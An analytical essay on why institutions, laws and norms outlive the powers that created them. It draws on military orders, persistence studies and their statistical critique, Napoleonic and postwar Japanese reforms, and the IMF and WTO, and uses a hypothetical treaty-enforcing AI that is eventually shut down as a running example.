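Useful work tends to survive, but doing it does not save an organisation. Catherine the Great kept the Jesuits because she needed their schools. Poland–Lithuania also needed the schools but kept the teachers without the society, and Spain's king expelled the teachers too. An order's survival depended on whether a ruler beyond the pope's reach was prepared to protect the organisation itself. The Habsburgs did this for the Teutonic Order after 1809. The Templars had no such protector in France, and in Portugal the king preserved their people and property only under another name.

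What happens to a fallen order's buildings, land and staff depends mainly on whether there is a willing heir. The Hospitallers and the UN could both use what their predecessors left, and in each case an authority was ready to grant it to them. The Hanseatic League had no single heir because its towns already owned nearly everything, and national governments took over protecting trade without needing its offices.

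None of the six orders recovered the armed force it lost in its final defeat. People could take over the law courts, schools and hospitals without taking over the knights. That separation might be harder with a dominant AI if the same system handled both administration and weapons, because whoever took over its administrative role might also gain its power to coerce.

The Warsaw Pact is the most worrying comparison for the Administrator, the imaginary AI that enforces a weapons treaty. If the states had come to value having their disputes settled, they would have reason to keep funding the courts once the Administrator was shut down, whatever they thought of it. But if they had attended only because of the drones, the courts might close within a year. An observer could find it hard to tell which was true while the drones were still flying.

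### Names without successors

An order's name can survive or return without the order itself. The lawyers of London's Inner and Middle Temple take their name from the Templar property where their predecessors settled, but they are not a continuation of the order. Some people have also wrongly believed that Freemasonry descends from the Templars.

The Temple's documented successors can be traced through papal bulls, lawsuits, property transfers and the names of former members. The Freemasons' claim to descend from the Templars has a four-century gap in the record. Freemasons founded their first grand lodge in London in 1717. In the 1730s Andrew Michael Ramsay, a Scottish mason in France, gave a speech tracing the movement to the crusaders, though he did not name the Templars. In the 1750s a German baron, Karl Gotthelf von Hund, built a masonic system around the story that Templars had escaped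 to Scotland and continued in secret. Its members asked for proof, and at a congress in Wilhelmsbad in 1782 they gave up the claim to be the Templars' true successors.

A separate group in Paris produced a charter in the early nineteenth century, supposedly begun in 1324 and signed by every secret grand master since Molay. Historians generally regard it as a forgery. Masonic bodies that call themselves Knights Templar today usually claim inspiration from the medieval order rather than direct descent. The legend led people to found real societies, which is a legacy of a kind, but they took the name and symbols from books about the Templars and their own imaginations.

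## How long do the effects of a vanished power last in a society?

Deeds and lawsuits show who inherited the Templars' land, but there are no such documents for the habits people learn under a power that later falls. Economists and political scientists look for those habits with persistence studies, which use statistics to link a past institution or event to differences measured long afterwards. The best-known studies report effects lasting centuries. Since 2019, a dispute over their statistics has made many of these results much less certain.

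### Comparing the two sides of an old border

The Habsburg Empire ruled much of central and eastern Europe until it broke up at the end of the First World War. Historians have described its officials as fairly honest and hard-working, and consider its administration better than those of the neighbouring Ottoman and Russian empires. In *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, Becker and Woessmann (2013) summarise a study they did with Katrin Boeckh and Christa Hainz on whether people on former Habsburg land still trust the state more.

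The old Habsburg border runs through five modern countries: Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. People on both sides of it have lived under the same national governments for generations, so comparing them can help show the empire's lasting effects. Comparing the Czech Republic with Bulgaria would not, because the two countries differ in far more than which empire once ruled them. The researchers used a 2006 household survey to compare people in the same country who lived within 200 kilometres of each other across the old border.

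In simplified form, they estimated an equation like this:

*y*ᵢ = β*H*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ + γ*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is how much person *i* trusts the courts, and *H*ᵢ is 1 if that person lives on former Habsburg land and 0 otherwise. The term *c*ᵢ is the same for everyone in a country, *x*ᵢ covers personal details such as education, religion and wealth, and *u*ᵢ is everything else. The number of interest is β, the gap in trust between the two sides. Suppose 40 per cent of Romanians on the Habsburg side trust the courts and 30 per cent on the other side do, while the figures for Poland are 50 and 40. Then β is 10 percentage points, and Poles' higher overall trust does not affect it.

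People on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to pay bribes when dealing with them. A separate survey of firms also found more trust in the courts on the Habsburg side.

The hard part of any persistence study is ruling out differences that existed before the empire. The Habsburgs might have acquired places that were already better run. Becker and Woessmann report that the two sides of the former Habsburg border lie at similar altitudes and show no significant differences in the size of medieval cities, access to medieval trade routes or the presence of a bishop's town. Trust might also rise steadily from east to west across the whole region. To check, the researchers moved the border 100 kilometres in each direction on the map and repeated the comparison. A steady rise would have produced a gap at the false borders too, but they found none.

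The effect was also narrow. People on the Habsburg side were no more likely to trust other people or to join civic organisations, and the two sides did not differ significantly in their trust in presidents or parliaments. This fits the idea that people learned to trust the local officials they dealt with.

The effect did not depend on how long the Habsburgs had ruled a place, a result that is harder to interpret. Becker and Woessmann point out that it is consistent with models in which limited exposure has lasting effects. If those models are right, a power would not need centuries to have a lasting effect on a society. A sceptic could instead take the result as a reason to doubt that Habsburg rule caused the effect. If honest officials taught people to trust the courts, two hundred years of them should probably have built more trust than fifty.

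It is also unclear how the trust survived. So many people moved or fled after the empire fell that Becker and Woessmann doubt families alone could have passed it on. Schools and everyday dealings with officials may have helped. A clerk who never asks for bribes gives people a reason to trust the office, and it is harder for officials to ask for bribes from people who don't expect to pay them. The Habsburg legacy might then include courts that still work better, as well as attitudes.

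Families seem to have mattered more on another part of the border. Peisakhin (2014), in *Long Run Persistence of Political Attitudes and Behavior*, surveyed elderly villagers within 30 miles of the old line between the Austrian and Russian empires, in what is now Ukraine. Neighbouring communities on opposite sides differed by 30 to 70 percentage points on questions about Russia. He attributes this to families passing their political identities on to their children throughout the Soviet period, when the state was teaching everyone the same thing.

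The Habsburgs' legacy varied by region. They kept a strip of land along the Ottoman border, the Military Frontier, under military administration. *History matters* studies the part now in Croatia and finds that it is poorer today and has higher unemployment than the rest of the country. The results for courts and police may therefore reflect one kind of Habsburg administration more than the empire as a whole.

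### Effects that seem to have lasted for centuries

The longest-lasting effects in this literature mostly involve religious organisations. From 1609 until the Spanish crown expelled them in 1767, Jesuits ran missions among the Guaraní people of what are now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay, where they taught reading, writing and crafts. Felipe Valencia Caicedo, in *The Mission* (2019), found that people near these missions still have 10 to 15 per cent more education than people elsewhere in the Guaraní region, and incomes about 10 per cent higher. Because the Jesuits could have picked places that would have prospered without them, he also compared their missions with ones they had abandoned and with nearby missions run by Franciscans, who put less emphasis on schooling. The places where the Jesuits had stayed and taught did better than both.

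The medieval Church may have had a much wider effect through its marriage rules. It banned marriage between cousins, and for a time between far more distant relatives, which made it harder for large families to keep property and loyalty within the clan. Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich make this argument in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019). They found that populations that had spent longer under the Western Church had weaker kinship ties, and that people in societies with weaker ties were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. They reported similar patterns among countries, regions within Europe and the children of immigrants.

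The argument is that the Church changed kinship and that the change in kinship then changed psychology. Either step could be wrong even if the other is right. The legacy is also unusual because the Church presumably did not aim to make people individualistic. The Church still exists, but it has mostly lost its power to decide whom Europeans may marry.

Anna Grzymala-Busse, a political scientist, argues in *Sacred Foundations* (2023) that the Church also served as a template for European states. Medieval kings had few ways to tax, keep records or run courts, and the Church was already doing all three. Rulers hired clergy and copied their methods. They also borrowed ideas about representation and consent from church councils. The popes' long conflict with the German emperors helped keep central Europe divided. On this account, the Church's administrative methods could outlast its power because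 kings had adopted them, and some used them against the pope.

### Effects that faded or reversed

A single modern survey can detect a difference but cannot show how fast it is shrinking. Suppose trust in the courts is 5 points higher on one side of a border, a century after an empire fell. The gap may always have been 5 points, in which case it could last indefinitely. Or it may have started at 20 points and halved every fifty years, in which case it will be just over 1 point after another century. Researchers need measurements from at least two dates to distinguish these possibilities.

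*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked Germans whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. East Germans wanted the state to do considerably more than West Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income. But the gap was closing, mainly because East Germans were changing their minds rather than because older ones were dying. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear within one or two generations (20 to 40 years). East Germany lasted 41 years, so its effect on these attitudes might last about as long as the state did, or less.

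The size of communism's effect on East Germany is uncertain, because some of what looks like its legacy may be older or may reflect who stayed. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that many statistics from before the Second World War already differed across what became the border between East and West Germany. After the war, about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up, and the people who left were not typical.

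Robbert Maseland's *Is Colonialism History?* (2018) found a similar decline in Africa. The colonial past of African countries became less strongly related to their institutions and incomes as time passed after independence. Anyone who had measured this relationship only in the first years of independence would have overestimated how long it would last.

Hostility can last without any ruler to enforce it. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), found that nearly six centuries later, the towns with these massacres had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations than the towns without them. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, including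 members of the Hanseatic League. Traders had reason to deal with outsiders, and newcomers had not grown up with the local prejudice.

The Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, may have made its subjects' descendants less likely to follow rules, the opposite of what its rulers wanted. From the seventeenth century it had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while its neighbours had much weaker governments. Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel (2017) compared people whose ancestors had lived inside the kingdom with those whose ancestors had lived just outside it. In games played for real money, the descendants of the kingdom's subjects were more likely to cheat. One explanation is that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when a state already enforces them.

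If that explanation is right, good enforcement could undermine the norms it seems to support. The Administrator might catch treaty violators so reliably that parents and teachers would stop explaining why the weapons were wrong. Once the technicians switched it off, the taboo could be weaker than if the Administrator had never existed.

### Why neighbouring places can mislead

Most of these findings come from comparing places, and neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has argued since 2019 that researchers have not allowed for this properly and so have greatly overestimated how strong their evidence is.

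Researchers usually judge a result by its *t* statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how far off the estimate could be by chance. Suppose the estimated trust gap across a border is 10 points with a standard error of 2, so *t* is 5. If there were really no gap, chance would produce a *t* that large less than once in a million times. But if the researchers have miscalculated and the standard error is really 6, *t* is only about 1.7, and chance would produce that about one time in ten. In the slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of 25 studies have a *t* above 3.3, and six have a *t* above 5.1.

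Standard errors come out too small when neighbouring places are counted as separate pieces of evidence. If ten villages in one valley share a landlord, a road and a dialect, surveying all ten adds little to surveying two. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed this with invented maps of 250 towns. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, which each varied smoothly across the map but were generated independently. Standard methods found a *t* above 2, the usual threshold for a significant result, in 38 per cent of the maps, when the correct figure is about 5 per cent. They found a *t* above 4 in 8 per cent. Neighbouring towns were so alike that all 250 gave an estimate of the average about as precise as 12 unrelated towns would have given.

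Broad geographic trends can also suggest a historical cause where there is none. Northern Italy differs from southern Italy in hundreds of ways, so almost any historical variable that changes from north to south will seem to explain almost any modern outcome that does the same.

Conley and Kelly built a test for real studies out of this idea. They first remove any broad trend from the historical variable, then measure how quickly the resemblance between places fades with distance. They assume that the spatial part of the correlation between two places a distance *h* apart is

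*K* = e⁻ʰᐟᶿ

where θ depends on the data. The correlation falls to about 37 per cent at distance θ and 14 per cent at twice that distance. They then generate many artificial variables with the same pattern, which by construction have no connection with the modern outcome, and put each one through the original study's method in place of the real history. A sound method should declare about 5 per cent of the fakes significant. For the median study it declared 27 per cent.

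Their correction also has two parts. The first adds a flexible surface to the regression to absorb gradual changes from place to place. The second groups the places into a few large regions, usually four, and treats each as roughly one independent piece of evidence. With only four regions, *t* has to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### The findings that have been re-tested

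Conley and Kelly applied their methods to one leading regression from each of 30 well-known studies. Ten of the results were no longer significant at the 5 per cent level after they adjusted only for simple geographic factors such as latitude and longitude. With the full correction, two of the 30 were significant at that level, and three more came close.

The 30 studies include those by Valencia Caicedo, Schulz and colleagues, and Voigtländer and Voth. They also include Melissa Dell's (2010) study of the *mita*, a system under which Spain forced Andean communities to send men to its mines. Dell compared households on either side of the system's old boundary in Peru, much as the Habsburg researchers did in eastern Europe. Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth (2021), whose study is also among the 30, found that parts of Spain where the Inquisition was most active are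 poorer today.

The table gives *p*-values, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real link. The last column uses the correction with large regions.

| Link tested | Observations | *p* with original method | *p* with simple geographic trend | *p* with full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesuit missions and literacy | 548 | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Kinship ties and individualism | 85 | Below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.28 |
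| Medieval massacres and Nazi votes | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| The *mita* and household consumption | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| The Inquisition and income | 546 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Of the results Conley and Kelly re-tested, the link between literacy and distance from a mission weakened most. A simple function of latitude and longitude accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in that distance, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of being near a mission from the effect of being in that part of South America. More than half of the artificial variables were also significant under the original method. This seriously weakens the claim that literacy declines with distance from the missions. It is less of a problem for the comparison with abandoned and Franciscan missions, which is the better evidence and which Conley and Kelly did not re-test.

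The re-test of Schulz and colleagues' work covered the link between kinship and individualism across countries. It did not cover the earlier link, from the Church to kinship, or the comparisons within Europe. Comparisons across countries are weak evidence for the link between kinship and individualism anyway, because the test includes only 85 countries and neighbouring countries share a great deal besides marriage customs.

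The link between medieval massacres and Nazi votes held up better. Controlling for simple trends did not weaken it. With the full correction the *p*-value was 0.07, and in further checks with three to five regions it ranged from 0.09 to 0.12, so the evidence is suggestive but no longer strong. The re-test covered votes but not the violence of the 1920s, which is more like the original massacres.

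Even the Inquisition result, one of the two that were still significant, depends on the method. When Conley and Kelly estimated the effect separately in each of four regions and compared the estimates, they could not distinguish it from zero. In 18 of the 27 studies they could divide into regions, the effect in at least one region had the opposite sign to the overall effect.

They did not re-test the Habsburg, East German, African or Kuba findings, or Grzymala-Busse's work on European states. *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, the Habsburg study by Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, has some protection against trends because it lets trust vary smoothly with both latitude and longitude and looks for a sudden jump at the border. Its false borders also help. But neither method fully deals with clusters of similar neighbours, and Dell's result shows that a border comparison can weaken considerably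 in a re-test. The study also has far fewer independent comparisons than people surveyed, because there was only one Habsburg Empire and its border crosses only five modern countries.

This criticism applies less to the East German estimate, at least as a measure of fading. Geography did not change between 1997 and 2002, so it cannot easily explain why the gap narrowed. Nor can it easily explain the decline that Maseland found. Studies that follow an effect over time may therefore be more reliable about how long legacies last than the more famous studies that find a trace after several centuries, and they suggest that legacies fade sooner.

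### How far the criticism goes

The criticism has become more precise. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) found that in most of the 27 studies he analysed, replacing the historical variable with artificial noise often made the regression fit better. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied three simple checks for trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half. Kelly's joint paper with Timothy Conley, who devised the most widely used correction for spatial data in 1999, appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

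Defenders of persistence studies can find some of their best arguments in that joint paper. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not mean there was no effect, because the data may be too similar from place to place to reveal one. They also warn that a weak regression doesn't discredit the others in the same study, and they say they have no interest in disproving individual findings. Their correction is also strict. With four regions, a *t* of 1.96, which would normally count as significant, has a *p*-value of 0.14, so a real but modest legacy could easily fail the test.

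If, as that defence holds, researchers cannot use the data to tell a real legacy from noise, they also cannot cite the data as proof that legacies last for centuries. They have to rely more on other evidence, such as school records, letters and court files that trace a practice from one generation to the next. Conley and Kelly conclude that history's effects may be as powerful as enthusiasts claim or as slight as most historians suspect.

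Some researchers have changed their methods in response. A later version of *Jihad over Centuries* (2022), a study of the historical roots of today's jihadist violence, cites Conley and Kelly, adds controls for latitude and longitude, and recalculates its standard errors with cut-off distances of up to 1,000 kilometres. The main results were still significant at the 5 per cent level with the largest of those standard errors. However, in Conley and Kelly's simulations, a correction based on a cut-off distance still produced too many false results when even distant places were similar.

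A researcher who uses Conley's 1999 correction has to decide how far apart two places must be before their errors count as unrelated. According to *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026), the standard errors first grow as this distance increases and then shrink again. A distance that is too long can therefore make weak evidence look strong, just as one that is too short can. The paper proposes a rule for choosing the distance that kept false positives at or near 5 per cent in simulations based on the map of the United States. Economists have not settled on one remedy. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed in 2024 that the usual corrections can fail altogether when places are related over very long distances, and they recommend analysing the differences between places instead of their levels.

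Researchers choose which vanished powers to study, and better standard errors would not correct for that choice. Researchers have the same reason to overlook forgotten powers as historians of the cross-border orders do, and a journal is more likely to publish a six-hundred-year effect than a finding of no effect. The average length of the published effects would therefore overstate how long a typical power's influence lasts, even if every one of them were real. Nobody has compiled a list of vanished powers to correct for this, as Dijkstra and colleagues could for international organisations.

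## Why do some rules outlive the power that made them?

Lübeck's town law outlasted the Hanseatic League by more than two centuries, but the League's trading privileges did not. Persistence studies can at best estimate how long such legacies last. To predict which rules will last, we need to know what people would lose by dropping each rule once nobody enforces it.

### A standard and a levy

Suppose that many ports exchange cargo records, and that each port keeps its records in format A or format B. Two ports that both use A gain 2 each from an exchange. Two that both use B gain 3 each, because B is the better format. If their formats differ, they cannot read each other's records and gain nothing. When a share *q* of the other ports uses B, and a port deals with all of them equally, its average gain is

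2(1 − *q*) with A, or 3*q* with B

B is the better choice only if 3*q* > 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/5, so no port will leave A until more than 40 per cent of the others use B.

Suppose a dominant power made every port use A and has since fallen. A port's gain would drop from 2 to 0 if it alone switched to B. Nobody switches, even if everybody knows that B is better, so A stays in use with no one enforcing it.

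A group of ports could switch to B together, but every port would be worse off for a time. If 41 per cent of them moved, they would get about 1.23 each and the others about 1.18, down from 2. The rest would then have a reason to follow, and once they all had, every port would get 3. An authority over all the ports could avoid these losses by ordering them to switch on the same day, as Sweden's government did with drivers in 1967, when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right. If the dominant power was the only body that could give such an order, its fall makes its standard harder to replace.

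A levy works differently when ports pay it only to avoid a fine. Suppose the same power charged each port 1 a year for a fleet that no port wanted. A port that refused to pay had a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 10, so refusing cost 2 on average, compared with 1 for paying. Once the fleet has gone, refusing costs nothing, however many other ports still pay, so the payments stop at once.

### Why leaving gets harder with time

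The ports keep A because so many others use it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, treats this as one case of a wider process, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. His example is an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw raises one colour's share from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, no single draw can change the shares by one percentage point. The shares settle over time, but nobody could have predicted their final values at the start. By this reasoning, a rule that a power imposes while a field is new can matter far more than one it imposes later.

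Pierson takes four sources of the process from the economist Brian Arthur. People who have paid to set up a system want to get more use out of it, and they get better at running it with practice. They gain from doing what others do, as the ports did. They also try to back the option they expect others to choose, which helps it win. Douglass North, another economist, applied all four to institutions and added that people work to become skilled at whatever the rules reward, even if that is piracy.

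The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that bad choices often last when people could correct them, because an investor who spots a better product can make money by backing it. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for firms but much less for politics, where nobody can patent a better constitution. Politicians bear the burdens of a reform now, while its benefits may arrive under their successors, and many constitutions require large majorities for any change. Pierson's argument explains how a poor rule could last, but it is less useful for predicting which ones will.

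People who profit from a rule defend it more actively. A ruler's personal favourites may lose everything when he falls, but if his laws have given thousands of families land or opened a trade to them, those families have a reason to fight repeal and perhaps the money to do it. They can win even when most people would gain from repeal, because each of those people may gain too little to bother fighting for it. Pierson adds that people with authority can rewrite the rules to increase their own power, so a small early advantage may grow until nobody challenges it openly.

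### Founding costs more than upkeep

After the Second World War, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) argued that governments could keep cooperating through such institutions as American dominance declined, because an international regime (the rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in some field) is easier to maintain than to create. Founders have to discover what the others want and persuade them to trust the arrangement. Once the regime exists, officials know their foreign counterparts and have reliable information about them, so each new agreement is easier to reach.

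Suppose a trade court costs 100 to found and 5 a year to run, and its work is worth 6 a year to its members. They would not found it today, because a net gain of 1 a year would take a century to repay the founding cost. But once it exists, they have no reason to close it. A better court with the same costs, worth 8 a year, would take fifty years to repay its founding cost because it would add only 2 a year to the members' gain, so they may keep the old court even if they all consider it second-rate.

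Some rules tempt everyone to cheat, and sunk costs don't remove the temptation. Suppose that two states each gain 3 a year while both keep a weapons ban. A state that secretly breaks it gains 5 a year until the other notices, after which both rearm and gain 1 a year. Let δ be the value a government puts on next year's gain compared with this year's. If the other state notices after *k* years, keeping the ban is at least as good as cheating when

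3/(1 − δ) ≥ [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2

If the other state notices a violation after a year, a government will keep following the rule as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one (δ = 0.5). If detection takes ten years, it must value next year about 93% as much (δ ≈ 0.93). Quick, reliable information can therefore sustain such a rule without an enforcer, and Keohane thinks supplying that information is one of the main things regimes do.

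He also stresses reputation and links between issues. A government that breaks trade rules to protect its makers of nuts and bolts may find foreign markets closing to its semiconductors. He puts less faith in formal punishment. By the time he wrote, GATT members had used its retaliation provisions only once, without success.

### Norms that people hold as their own

People also keep rules that they would feel ashamed to break. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe how a norm can reach this point internationally. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt it. Once about a third of states have done so, others tend to follow quickly in a "norm cascade", many of them because they want other states to think well of them. In the last stage people stop seeing the norm as a choice. For example, governments no longer debate whether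 slavery might be useful. Professional training helps because newcomers learn the norm as part of the job.

A long list of supporters is poor evidence of conviction, since many may have joined for the sake of their standing. A widely supported norm can still fail in the few places where keeping it is dangerous. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to leave the treaty in 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most other members stayed, but they gave up little by keeping the ban.

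### The same name with different rules

Britain's House of Lords began to take shape in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of politics, as Mahoney and Thelen recount in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). It still sits, but most of its members now owe their seats to appointment, and it can only delay most laws that the elected chamber wants. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish several ways in which an institution can change like this without anyone abolishing it:

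- In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones, and the additions gradually do more of the work.
- In drift, people leave a rule alone while the world changes around it. Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, and inflation has since reduced what it buys by about a third.
- In conversion, officials or judges put an old rule to a new purpose.

They argue that the type of change depends on whether a rule's defenders can block formal changes and on how much freedom officials have in applying it. When the defenders are strong, layering is more likely if officials have little freedom, because opponents can only build around the rule, and drift is more likely if officials have wide freedom. Conversion is more likely when the defenders are weak and officials have room to reinterpret the rule.

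Rules that cross borders can also mean different things in different places. In *Transnational Legal Orders*, Halliday and Shaffer (2015) study the legal norms, organisations and people that shape how law works across many countries. They argue that a norm settles when people stop seriously disputing what it requires and when international bodies, national governments and local courts all apply much the same version. It can unsettle if its wording hid a disagreement, or if the people who have to apply it had no say in drafting it and begin to rework it. A dominant power is especially likely to impose rules on people who had no say. Its rules might look settled to its officials while local judges quietly ignored them, and those rules would already have little effect when the power fell.

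### Napoleon's code and Napoleon's blockade

French armies controlled the German Rhineland by 1795. Napoleon later put relatives in charge of satellite states further east and introduced his civil code there, which included equality before the law. After he fell in 1815, the code's fate varied from place to place. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) lists the dates for 19 German territories, seven of which show the range of outcomes.

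| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | French civil code in force | Guilds abolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | 1802–1900 | From 1795 |
| Palatinate | 19 | Bavaria | 1802–1900 | From 1795 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | 1810–15 | From 1809 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | 1808–14 | 1808–15, then from 1864 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | 1808–14 | 1808–16, then from 1869 |
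| Hanover | 3 | Old dynasty | 1808–13 | 1808–15, then from 1869 |
| Baden | 0 | Its own dynasty | 1810–1900 | From 1862 |

The returning princes of Brunswick, Hesse-Kassel and Hanover rolled back most of the reforms because their claims to power depended on the old institutions. In the Rhineland, a new elite that owed its position to the reforms fought successfully to keep the French codes. Some of its members had bought Church land that the French had confiscated.

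Prussia took over both the Rhineland and Westphalia, but the Napoleonic Code survived only in the Rhineland. The simplest explanation is that Rhinelanders had lived under it longer, so more of them had something to defend and their lawyers had more practice with it. However, France had also annexed the Rhineland outright, which may explain part of the difference. Guilds stayed abolished in Westphalia too, probably because Prussia had already abolished them in its eastern provinces. Baden shows that a government could want the code without being occupied.

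Economic success probably did not save the code in 1815, because faster growth had not yet appeared. Acemoglu and colleagues find that by 1850 towns had grown no faster where French rule had lasted longer. Signs of faster growth appear only later in the century, and they are statistically significant in only some of the tests. The code's defenders more likely wanted to keep what the reforms had already given them.

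Napoleon's trade blockade had no such following. From 1806, under the Continental System, he forbade the countries he controlled to trade with Britain. Merchants and consumers across Europe paid for it, and smuggling spread. His brother Louis, whom he had made king of Holland, enforced it so weakly that Napoleon annexed the country in 1810. Russia reopened its ports to neutral ships later that year. The system broke down as French armies retreated in 1813, and no government tried to revive it. Napoleon had imposed the code and the blockade on much the same territories, but the blockade, much like the levy, had little support beyond its enforcer. It did benefit French cotton spinners, who had grown up without British competition, and the restored monarchy continued to protect them.

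### Japan's constitution after the occupation

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French reforms succeeded partly because they were radical enough to weaken the old elites, and they see a parallel in Germany and Japan after 1945. They admit they cannot prove this. But in Japan, a single occupier imposed several rules, which can be compared with one another.

American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. It came into force in May 1947, and Japan has never amended it, even though the occupation ended in April 1952. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum, and parliament did not pass a law on how to hold such a referendum until 2007. The conservatives who governed for most of this period wanted changes, but for decades their opponents held enough seats to block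 them.

Article 9, which renounces war and bars Japan from maintaining armed forces, also gained defenders its drafters had not planned for. By the early 1950s the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and Vice-President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo in 1953 that disarming the country had been a mistake. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida used the article to resist American pressure for a large army. Many voters, remembering the war, came to regard the article as their own.

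The wording of Article 9 of Japan's constitution has survived, but the rule has weakened. Japan created its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the article to let them help defend an ally under attack. This looks like conversion, although Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts drift when a rule's defenders can block amendments and officials have wide freedom in applying it.

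Some of the other reforms from the American occupation of Japan lasted, and some did not. The Americans made landlords sell most of their rented farmland to tenants, and the new owners became a large group of loyal conservative voters. No later government gave the land back. The occupiers also broke up the national police into local forces, but many small towns could not afford them, and parliament reorganised the police in 1954. It replaced elected school boards with appointed ones in 1956. Millions of people had benefited from the land reform, but few people had much to lose from letting mayors appoint school boards.

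Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which restricts the country's army, outlived the American occupiers' control over Japanese law. But American troops stayed under a security treaty after the occupation ended in 1952, and American protection made it much easier for Japan to keep the article. Nobody knows whether it would have lasted without the alliance.

### The bodies the United States founded

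Keohane's evidence is open to a similar doubt. He observed that the IMF and GATT had outlived American dominance, but Bruce Russett objected in *Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (1985) that this dominance had not vanished. Supporters of the rival "hegemonic stability" theory expect cooperation to weaken as the leading state declines. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* notes that both camps cite the continued strength of the IMF and the liberal trade system as support. This evidence could not settle the dispute while the United States remained strong and broadly supportive of these institutions.

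An organisation can outlive its original rules, as the IMF did. It oversaw a system of fixed exchange rates that had collapsed by 1973, after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold on 15 August 1971. The IMF carried on and became better known for lending to countries in financial crises, which is another case of conversion.

A harder test began in 2025, when the United States turned against bodies it once led, though it had not lost its power. President Donald Trump ordered it to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. The WHO had to cut its budget and staff, but its other members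 still adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. UNESCO had survived two earlier American absences.

The United States stayed in the IMF, where it can block the biggest decisions because they need 85 per cent of the votes and it holds about 16.5 per cent. It also stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, but its refusal to approve new appeal judges caused the appeals court to stop working in December 2019. In 2025 it imposed tariffs far above the limits it had accepted.

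Other members responded much as Keohane would have predicted, by repairing the old institution, which was far easier than founding a new one. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals system using an arbitration clause already in the WTO's rules, and Japan and Britain joined later. But the substitute had decided only two appeals by the end of 2025, and it does not bind the United States. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place on the organisation's ordinary terms, down from about 80 per cent. The bodies have mostly survived so far, but they have not restrained their strongest member.

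### Which of the Administrator's rules would hold

Some rules made by the Administrator, the imaginary AI that enforces a weapons treaty for fifty years, would last longer than others. Ports would probably keep its format for cargo records for as long as their engineers could maintain the software, because no port could gain by changing alone. The treaty courts would also have a fair chance of surviving, because the states would already have paid to set them up and thousands of judges and officials would want to keep them. But somebody would still have to cover the running costs, and each state might hope that the others would. Any charge that paid for the Administrator's drones would end within the year.

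The ban itself would be harder to keep, because a state could gain by being the only one with the weapon. If human inspectors took ten years to notice a violation the Administrator would have noticed in one, only governments that valued next year almost as much as this one would keep the ban. The taboo would help, but the landmine treaty suggests that it would fail first in states with a threatening neighbour.

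The ban could also lose its effect through drift, without anyone breaking it. If any signatory could veto additions to the list of banned weapons, thirty years after the shutdown the list might still cover only weapons people knew how to make when the Administrator was running.

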